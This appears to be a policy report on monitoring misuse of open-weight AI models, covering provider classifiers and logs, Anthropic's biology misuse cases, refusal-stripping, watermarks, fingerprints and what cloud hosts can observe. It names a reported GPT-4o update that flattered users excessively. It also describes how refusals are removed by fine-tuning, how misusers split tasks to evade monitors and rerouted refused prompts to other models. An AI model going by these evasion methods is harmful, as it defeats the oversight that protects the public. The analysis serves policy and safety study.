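# Monitoring the use of open-weight AI models: why developers cannot do it, and whether chips or cloud companies could

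## What usage monitoring is and who is in a position to do it

Usage monitoring of AI means collecting and reviewing evidence of what people use a model for, to detect misuse. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do it routinely for the models they sell access to. They check accounts, screen requests and answers, keep logs for some weeks, and ban customers who break their rules. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot do the same, because the people who download it never need to contact the developer again. One proposed answer is to monitor use through the companies that rent out computing power or through the chips that do the computing. That proposal takes its idea of monitoring from what companies that sell access already do, which is more effective than one might guess but also misses more misuse.

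### Open and closed models

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable hardware can run the model. Running a model, as opposed to training it, is called inference. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a computer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, performs a long series of calculations on them using the weights, and produces the answer one token at a time.

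With a closed model, that computer belongs to the developer or to a company under contract with it. Users send prompts through an app or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) and get only the answers back. Anthropic's Claude models work this way. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with the hardware can run it, alter it and pass it on. The Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot are a prominent example. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a deployer that controls the API can verify customers, look for misuse and enforce its rules, but that open-weight models generally have no central point where this can be done.

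The developer of an AI model trains it and decides how to release it. The provider runs the model and offers access to it. The host owns or operates the computers on which someone else's model runs. Anthropic is both developer and provider of Claude, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access through their clouds. The provider of an open-weight model can be a firm the developer has never dealt with, or a user may run the model on a machine in the office, without a provider in the ordinary sense.

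### One prompt, from account to ban

Suppose someone wants Claude Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026, to help with research that would make a virus spread more easily.

Users of hosted models need an account. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also required some consumer users to provide a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The check applies only in a few situations, such as access to certain capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them in cases such as a user's appeal. This is some way short of the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks must do to establish who a customer is before serving them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern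 AI at the point of use, likewise reports that the large providers have authenticated accounts and traceable requests in production, but not full KYC.

The prompt then reaches an input filter. This is a classifier, a smaller AI system that developers train to recognise requests in a dangerous field. When the biology classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill, and notifies the user of the switch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that at launch the filter caught almost every biology question, including those from people asking about their lab results. A retrained version in August cut these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, as the virus prompt would if honestly worded.

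If a dishonestly worded prompt reaches the model, the model may still refuse, since it is trained to refuse dangerous requests. If it does answer, an output filter checks the answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, for the parallel case of hacking, why the company sets such filters to block many requests it knows are probably harmless. Most jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model or its filters) get a user only slightly past the point where blocking starts, so if the filters also block a wide margin of harmless material, the user usually reaches only that material. Anthropic does not expect the filters to stop every jailbreak, and relies partly on reviewing past use for patterns of misuse.

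Reviewing past use requires a log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, responses and classifier results. According to Ansari, Google's cloud service keeps them for 90 days by default and for 60 days under a special addendum for designated models, including Claude Fable and Mythos. Anthropic made 30 days of retention a condition of using Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said this change had real drawbacks with customers, but that it accepted them because the data let it research jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks.

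Many business customers dislike having their prompts stored, and providers have made exceptions for them. Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention, approved customers' content stays out of the logs, though OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a model from the arrangement for a particular customer to investigate severe risks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a compromise that OpenAI began testing in August. Automated checks run across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrow safety signal, while the prompts stay on the customer's systems or under encryption keys that the customer holds. Anthropic has since announced a softer rule of its own, under which the data stays on the customer's servers or with specified cloud companies.

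A monitor that judges each prompt as it arrives and stores nothing can miss serious misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while older zero-retention checks looked at each interaction alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes two examples. A weapons cell in northern Yemen, working on guidance software for rockets, divided the job among many sessions so that no single one revealed its purpose. A Chinese studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating-app personas on Claude, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to the model looked like those of any companionship app, and no single exchange showed the fraud. To detect such misuse, a reviewer needs stored conversations and a way to tell which ones belong to the same customer.

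The last step is a ban, and sometimes a report to the authorities or to other AI companies. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026. That figure covers bans for any breach of Anthropic's terms, including use from countries it does not serve, so it is a very poor measure of how much serious misuse the company finds.

### What monitoring found in biology

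Five biology cases in the same report, which Anthropic published in September 2026, are better evidence about serious misuse. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence that its own platform may have been misused to develop biological weapons.

The most detailed case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project was gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research makes genetic changes that give an organism a new or stronger property. Here the changes concerned the virus's ability to spread and to evade immunity. Anthropic's investigators looked further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but the work was to take place at a military research institute. They traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not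 sold. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed the software so that biology prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude.

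In another case, a researcher used thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters worked largely as intended, keeping the work on Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged mostly clerical. Filters did less in the other three cases. One customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and no filter intervened. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had built the classifier to keep known weapons from novices, and these projects involved expert work on new molecules with plausible medical uses.

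This partly supports the idea that monitoring use catches serious misuse. Anthropic learned of research that outsiders would have had great trouble discovering, and it did so by combining the text of conversations with facts about accounts, networks and institutions. The text alone would often have looked like ordinary science. But "misuse" is a strong word for what it found. Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists meant harm, and when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian work. Finding the chikungunya platform did not stop it for long, and outsiders cannot tell how many worse cases Anthropic missed.

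Still, none of the five cases would have been discovered if the scientists had run a model on their own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* credits the discovery in part to the closed system on which Claude runs. One of the weapons developers in Anthropic's report, a Chinese researcher building software to help suppress air defences, used Claude alongside a self-hosted model on an internal network, and Anthropic could read only the exchanges with Claude.

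### What the June 2026 export directive exposed

A provider that can read every prompt may know surprisingly little about the person typing. On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it, the letter required a licence before any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. (Anthropic tested the technique and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.)

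The order took effect at once. Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user, including Americans. The government approved Mythos 5's return to some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the lifting of the controls to several commitments, including that Anthropic would report malicious activity to the US government.

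The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka found it ironic that Anthropic had protected its users' privacy by not collecting their nationality, and that as a result an order about foreigners cut off everybody. The ID checks that had begun in April would not have been enough, because they reached only some users and Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which don't prove citizenship. A monitoring scheme whose rules depend on a customer's identity or location needs records that even the best-placed provider may not keep.

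The same episode also shows that Anthropic could withdraw two models worldwide in one step because it ran them itself. No one can withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, looks for other points of control after a developer has published the weights.

### What each layer can normally observe

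The host and the chip are below the provider, and an observer at each lower level can tell less about what the user is doing. The table describes the normal situation, without any special monitoring scheme. Its top row covers the developer of an open-weight model that other people run. The developer of a closed model is usually also its provider, and so can see what the provider sees.

| Layer | Content | Model identity | Customer | Volume | Place |
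|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (open-weight) | None | Knows what it published, not which altered copies are in use | None | Download counts at most | None |
| Provider | Prompts and outputs, though some contracts forbid keeping them | Known | Account and payment details, sometimes ID; not the people behind a reseller | Tokens per request | Region that served the request; the user's apparent location, which a proxy can falsify |
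| Host renting out machines | Within technical reach on ordinary machines, but hosts do not normally read it | Not reported; open to inference at best | Whoever rents the machine, not that customer's own users | Machine-hours, network traffic, power | The host's own data centre |
| Chip | Passes through, leaving no lasting record | Not recorded | None | Power draw and activity counters | Normally none |

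Some entries in the table are less definite than they look. For a provider, "place" generally means the region that admitted and routed a request, which Ansari cautions is not evidence of which physical machine did the work. A host has even less access to content if the customer rents machines with trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that the host is not supposed to be able to read. It has more access if it also acts as the provider, as Amazon does when it sells ready-made access to other companies' models.

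The provider's row also applies only to a provider that wants to monitor use. Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as having a working commercial basis today, but only when the deployer cooperates and the users have low to medium capability. He rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state running the model itself. Anyone can deploy an open-weight model, including the person others would most like to monitor. In that case, the host and the chipmaker are the only companies that might be able to see any of that person's use.

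### The argument for moving monitoring down

The idea that computing companies could police AI is older than the current worry about open weights. Ansari traces it to Egan and Heim, who proposed know-your-customer (KYC) duties for cloud companies that supply the computing power for advanced AI development, and to later work by Heim and others that described those companies as record-keepers and enforcers. Those proposals dealt mainly with training, where a few large, identifiable customers book long jobs. Inference involves a very large number of small requests, many of them from other programs. The argument that hosts or chips should do the monitoring that developers cannot extends the idea to everyday use of open-weight models, and it needs all of the following premises.

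1. **Watching use catches serious misuse.** It has to find dangerous activity that would otherwise go unnoticed, and find it early enough for someone to act.
2. **Developers of open-weight models cannot watch.** If they could keep some form of oversight after release, there would be less reason to ask anyone else.
3. **Running a capable model needs hardware that few companies make or operate.** Otherwise there is no small group of companies on which to place the duty.
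4. **Those companies can see enough to recognise misuse.** Knowing that a customer is running some large model all night is not enough if a hospital and a weapons programme look the same from the data centre.
5. **Misusers cannot cheaply move to unwatched hardware.** The premise allows for some leakage, but not for a scheme that mostly watches people with nothing to hide.
6. **The harm prevented outweighs the loss of privacy.** The comparison has to count everyone whose use comes under observation, and nearly all of them will be doing nothing wrong.

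## Why the developer of an open-weight model cannot watch its use

Companies that publish open weights mostly concede that they cannot watch what people do with them. Z.AI, the Chinese maker of the open-weight GLM models, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework lists the developer's loss of visibility first among misuse risks. This claim still needs examining, because a developer loses four separate things on release, and some of them look recoverable.

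Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot monitor its use, because users' requests no longer pass through the developer's computers and users can delete any monitoring code that comes with the model. The lack of monitoring matters more because users can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and the developer cannot take copies back.

### What a developer loses on release

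To run an open-weight model, a user loads the weights file into a separate program that does the calculations. Neither the file nor the program needs to contact the developer, and the model can run on a machine with no internet connection. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open weights, since some organisations must keep sensitive data on their own premises and others lack a reliable connection. A hospital can keep patients' records in the building by running a model locally, but the developer then can't see how the model is used. Because no traffic reaches the developer, it can't use the accounts, logs and bans that the provider of a closed model depends on, and it has no record that would connect any harm discovered later to a particular user.

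A developer could try to send its monitoring along with the model. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia already publish guard models, which check prompts and answers for signs of misuse, as companions to their main models. But a guard model is a separate component, and Casper and colleagues consider it trivial for anyone who holds the weights to switch such tools off. A component that reported usage back to the developer would be just as easy to leave out. (Guard models have their uses all the same. They prevent accidents, put off unsophisticated misusers and give honest companies something to build on. Someone who wants help with a weapon will simply not install one.)

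A model's refusals are in its weights, so nobody can remove them by deleting a component, but in practice this protects them very little. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a republished Financial Times investigation, describes how the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, that such models had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that this is a known technical challenge for all open models.

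The result extends beyond one tool or one model. Researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

Developers have tried to train models whose refusals are hard to remove. The usual attack is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples. Inventors of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. "Unlearning", which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, has been no more durable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,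 2025) cites research that reversed it with fewer than 100 examples.

Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a ten-minute job on Llama 3.3 doesn't show that anybody could do the same to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. But only one capable group has to do it, because that group can publish the stripped version for everyone else to download.

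Jailbreaks also defeat the refusals of closed models, but they may leave a trace in the provider's logs. When someone runs a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed on a private machine, the developer has nothing to review.

In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for users of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues recorded at more than 3 million downloads a month from the website Hugging Face. It could take the file down, which would make the model harder to find, but it cannot access or change the copies people already have. A corrected version would reach only those who chose to install it. Even if the developer of an open-weight model learned of serious misuse, it could not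 cut off the users' access, as Anthropic did when it banned the chikungunya researchers' accounts.

### Licences, marks and other substitutes

Developers have several partial substitutes for seeing how a model is used, the oldest of which is the licence. A developer can publish weights on condition that nobody uses them for, say, weapons or military work. A breach gives the developer grounds for legal action, but the developer first has to learn of it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited, and concludes that such terms are often hard to enforce. Meta could have checked the allegation against its own logs if the users had been customers of a Meta service, but it has no logs for a downloaded model. Users may also never see the licence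 terms, because people who alter a model and upload the result do not reliably include the original restrictions.

#### Watermarks in what a model writes

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets a detector recognise a model's output. One common method for text slightly favours some words over others, in a pattern too faint for readers to notice. The provider of a closed model can add the watermark on its own computers. Users of an open-weight model control the program that picks the words, so they can leave the watermark out.

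Researchers have therefore tried to train the signal into the weights, but a user might erase such a watermark by accident. Casper and colleagues report that these watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary modifications, such as fine-tuning the model, compressing it to fit a smaller machine, or merging it with another model.

If a watermark survives, it shows that a particular model probably wrote a particular text, but it does not identify the person who ran the model. This is useful to a social media platform tracing a propaganda campaign, because propaganda has to be published to work. It is no use against someone designing a weapon who keeps the texts private, because a detector needs a text to examine.

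#### Fingerprints that link a copy to its source

A fingerprint is used to identify which published model a file comes from. Some developers plant one, either as an odd behaviour that only a certain prompt triggers or as a pattern of small changes across the weights. Other methods need no planted fingerprint and instead compare two models' weights statistically to estimate whether one descends from the other or the two were trained independently.

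Comparing two models takes little computing power. If a company sells a service built on a model in breach of its licence, or if investigators recover a model from a criminal's server, a fingerprint could establish where the weights came from. Current methods have trouble with models merged from several others, models trained to imitate another's outputs, and models that someone has deliberately disguised. Tse and colleagues accept that determined users can defeat both fingerprints and watermarks in the weights, but argue that they make anonymous misuse harder and help with attribution afterwards. That seems right, but only if someone else has already found the model file.

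#### Public model hubs

Altered models often appear on public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model for others to download. A developer can search these hubs for descendants of its own models, and outsiders can learn the same way that thousands of stripped models exist and roughly how popular they are. But Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face by July 2025. Working out which models on a hub descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons with present methods, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. The hubs themselves struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

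Even a complete scan would measure supply, not use. Thirteen million downloads might include those by safety researchers, automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly, and people who tried a model only once. The count also leaves out copies passed between private machines.

#### The developer's own paid service

Many developers of open-weight models also sell access to them, and can study misuse of that service to infer what is happening elsewhere. Tse and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend drawing inferences from abuse of comparable closed systems. Such evidence can reveal types of misuse that a developer had not thought of. But it is a biased measure of how much misuse there is, because people with something to hide have a reason to avoid the monitored service, or to keep their worst work for a self-hosted model, as the Chinese air-defence researcher could have done.

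Nearly all these substitutes start from something that has already come to light, such as a text, a file, an upload or a complaint. The exception is the paid service, which covers only the people who use it. In the chikungunya case, an automatic check flagged a customer whom nobody had suspected. A developer of open weights cannot run such a check when people use the model on their own machines.

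### Hosted access, vetted holders and stolen weights

The developer of an open-weight model can monitor some of its use if it also sells hosted access. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro into its own apps and API in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Until it did so, as Maier (2026) remarked in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, "open-weight" described an intention, and Moonshot was in the same position as the provider of any closed model. Even after publishing the weights, a developer can still read what its own customers send, subject to its contracts with them, but it cannot monitor people who do not want to be monitored.

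The weaker version is enough to support the argument about monitoring hosts and chips, but it makes the problem somewhat less serious. The largest models are expensive to run, and some misusers are careless or lazy, so some will use a hosted service instead of running the model themselves. The developer will catch a few of them on its own service, and other companies will catch a few on theirs if they check for misuse.

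A developer can release weights only to approved laboratories or security firms, under contracts that require them to keep logs and admit auditors. It then knows who has the model and can hold them to account. Tse and colleagues think such arrangements preserve many of the benefits of openness, including outside scrutiny. However, the developer still sees no traffic, only what the holders report, and it can check those reports only as far as the contract allows. If one holder leaks the weights, the model effectively becomes open-weight, and perhaps nobody will admit to the leak. The arrangement therefore depends on keeping the number of holders small.

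Some technical methods let a developer release a model but stay involved in every use of it. In a split deployment, the user's machine runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the model cannot produce a token without contacting the developer. According to Casper and colleagues, the constant exchange of data makes the model slow, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, though nobody yet understands well how hard that would be for a large model. In another approach, the developer publishes an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing systems of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, about a hundred-thousandth the size of Kimi K3. Casper and colleagues don't count either approach as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the full model independently.

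The developer of a closed model faces the same problem if its weights are stolen, because a thief can run the model out of the developer's sight, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. The developer may be worse off in one respect, since it may not know about the theft and may still believe that its logs cover all use of the model. A fingerprint would help to prove ownership if the copy surfaced. Developers cannot watch the use of a model when someone else holds the weights, whatever the licence says, so a monitoring scheme that worked at the host or in the chip might also be of some use against thieves.

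### What developers can do before release

A developer that cannot monitor how its model is used has to estimate before release what the worst user could do with it. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release. They also want a lower threshold for calling it dangerous than for an equally capable closed model, because developers can't use monitoring to reduce the risk.

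A developer can make the estimate by attacking its own model. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, fine-tuning the model for biological and hacking tasks and comparing the result with other models. Few others have reported doing so. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the ten most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025 and found such a test only for gpt-oss. The documentation for six of the ten mentioned filtering training data for safety, mostly in a few sentences or a paragraph, and none mentioned releasing in stages or tracing copies. Developers may have done more than they wrote down, and practice has changed since, particularly at Moonshot and Z.AI.

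#### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data has an advantage over refusals because a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. The evidence for filtering is fairly good for some subjects. In work that Casper and colleagues describe, a filter for biological threats used less than 1% as much computing power as the training itself, and the model withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents.

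Thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it is unclear whether the attacker can get suitable training data. Even thorough filtering cannot stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered model had learned little about biological threats, but it could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Filtering also does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's study as finding that its filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned in the Financial Times investigation that a model with no knowledge of harmful material might fail to recognize when someone is using it for harm.

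Hacking is hard to filter out of training because breaking software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it. The most prominent attempt so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, Moonshot found that hacking material had got into two stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. These were mid-training, which follows the first bulk training on text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

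On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, while a version trained without the removal of hacking skills scored 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the predecessor's score as 33%. The removal therefore eliminated 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Most of the gain presumably came from the model's general improvement at programming, which Moonshot could hardly have removed without giving up the product.

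The reduction may also be temporary. The best evidence that filtering has lasting effects comes from pretraining, the bulk training at the start, but the removal Moonshot described was in later stages. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If that base already contains much of the relevant knowledge, someone with hacking data and enough hardware may be able to train the missing skill back in.

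Moonshot's stated aim was modest in any case. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit is relative to all models, including closed ones, so as closed models improve, Moonshot could release a more dangerous open-weight model and still meet it. The delay may be short, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had put open models only four to seven months behind closed ones, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

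#### Outside tests and staged releases

A developer can also let others test the model before releasing the weights. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In between, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, was mildly reassuring. Kimi K3 was tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of success. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.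 Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

Three months later, Moonshot's own hacking score had risen from 33% to 81% with K3.1 Pro, even after the removal. A test before release is evidence about one model, and a developer can publish the next before anyone has had much time to see how people used the last. Monitoring avoids this weakness because it continues for as long as people use the model.

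Z.AI went further with GLM-5.3 in August. It gave vetted security partners access first, then offered wider access through its API, and published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with near-state-of-the-art hacking skills would probably make threats grow much faster. Two weeks of hosted use can show a developer how early users behave and give defenders time to prepare, but it is unlikely to reveal much about patient misusers, who have good reason to wait for the weights.

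### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a public argument began over whether developers' loss of control justifies restricting open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated July 24, whose 25 signatories include Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. They acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, but they say prohibition is the wrong response.

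The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among suppliers, and free customers from dependence on a single company. They also argue that open weights improve safety. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt. Closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if everybody relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many independent researchers can look for flaws and build safeguards. The signatories also defend distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against its unlawful uses.

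Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and Amodei wrote that it had never advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, a risk he considers the same whether or not the weights are public. His secondary fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that their own goals will go wrong. He thinks open weights may carry more risk in these cases because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

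Instead of a ban, Amodei asked the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against smuggling, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its confident claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects the reverse, since a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He wanted testing to settle such questions.

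Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. The letter's argument about defenders is persuasive for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it, but weaker for biology, which the signatories do not discuss. Amodei acknowledged that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective. It would therefore need China's agreement, because several of the strongest open-weight models come from there. The British and American institutes had just shown that they could test a Chinese model before its weights came out, but they had no power to delay the release.

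Both sides agree that developers cannot monitor the use of open-weight models, and none of their proposals would let anyone see how people use a model after release. Chip controls affect who can train and run a model, and testing affects which models are released. Amodei's objection to the ban also has some force against monitoring schemes. He argued that a rule binding legitimate American businesses does nothing about bad actors, who are unlikely to be among those businesses.

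## What cloud and hosting companies can see

Cloud and hosting companies are obvious candidates to monitor open-weight models in place of the developer, because many people rent chips to run large models. To do this, a host must be able to see enough to recognise misuse. How much it can see depends on whether it sells ready-made access to a model, rents out ordinary machines, or rents out machines designed to prevent the host from seeing what runs on them.

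### A managed endpoint

Some hosts run an open-weight model on their own machines and sell access to it through an API, a service called a managed endpoint. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both offer open-weight models this way, alongside closed ones. Because the host is also the provider, it can see what Anthropic sees when someone uses Claude.

A hosting company can also filter how people use the models it runs. Users can alter a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but Ansari points out that this doesn't affect the host's filter, which is a separate program on the host's own machines. Someone who fine-tunes a model and then pays a host to run it still has to get past the host's classifiers and can lose the account. A host that wants to can therefore monitor an open-weight model about as closely as a closed one.

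At least one host already monitors content sent to models it did not develop. Google runs a classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Anthropic's models on Vertex AI, separately from Anthropic's checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that existing laws oblige computing companies to detect and report this material.

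For other kinds of misuse, hosts leave more to the customer. Amazon sells its filter, Guardrails, as an extra that the customer configures. Google lets customers choose how strictly to block four categories of content, including "dangerous content". These tools help an honest business that worries about its users, but a business that is itself misusing a model would presumably choose the loosest setting or not buy the filter.

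Contracts also determine what the host keeps. Google keeps its own abuse-monitoring logs, but when a customer wants a full record of requests and responses from another company's model, Google writes it to a database that the customer owns. The developer of a closed model can require more data retention, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. An open-weight model comes with only its licence, so unless the licence or the law requires monitoring, each host decides how closely to monitor use. Ansari's evidence on hosts' current practice comes from Amazon and Google, not from the smaller companies that specialise in hosting open-weight models. There is no particular reason to expect those companies to monitor as much.

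### A rented virtual machine

A host can also rent out a computer and let the customer install and run the software. Usually the customer gets a virtual machine, a portion of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one. A program called a hypervisor divides up the physical machine and keeps its customers separate from each other. The customer downloads the weights, starts an inference program and sends it prompts over an encrypted connection. None of this passes through a service where the host would normally read it.

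The host could still get at the prompts, because the hypervisor controls the machine's memory. On ordinary hardware, an operator could copy that memory and search it for text. But this would amount to breaking into a customer's system, and cloud companies sell their services partly on the promise that they won't. Under the usual division of responsibility, as Heim and colleagues describe it, the host secures the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer looks after its own data and decides who may use it. A host's terms of service can forbid harmful uses, and Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts extend those terms to cover AI. Such a ban would give the host grounds to act on a complaint but wouldn't help it detect harmful use.

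Cloud engineers face this lack of visibility in their ordinary work. Chen, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is believing*, studied how a host can find faults that slow a customer's AI job without crashing it. They consider it unreasonable to ask cloud customers to run software inside their machines, as many existing tools require. They built a system called Unveil that uses only measurements available to the host from outside.

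In one test of the monitoring system Unveil, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on two virtual machines and deliberately placed a communication process on the side of the computer far from the network card, which made the job take 10.5% longer. Unveil identified the fault correctly. More than half of the readings that Prodigy, an older system, took from healthy runs were above its alarm threshold, and a third system could not distinguish healthy runs from faulty ones. In wider tests, Unveil recovered a 7% loss of output and cut response delays by up to 43%, while using less than 2% of the machine's capacity.

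So a host can learn a lot from outside about how well a machine is running. But Unveil matches its measurements against a library of known faults, each of which physically affects the hardware, and a misuser's job may run without any of them.

### A rented machine under confidential computing

A customer who does not want to trust the host to leave its data alone can rent a machine with a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it. Before sending any weights or prompts, the customer can get a signed report from the chip showing what software it has loaded. The host still knows whom to bill and can measure power use and network traffic. But it can read nothing of substance unless the customer provides it, so what the contract allows it to read hardly matters.

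Customers can already buy confidential computing. Google rents out confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia has documented confidential computing on its H100 and B200 chips. But in May 2026, none of the managed services that Ansari examined let customers run prompts inside a trusted execution environment through the API. For now, confidential computing is mostly for customers willing to set up the model themselves.

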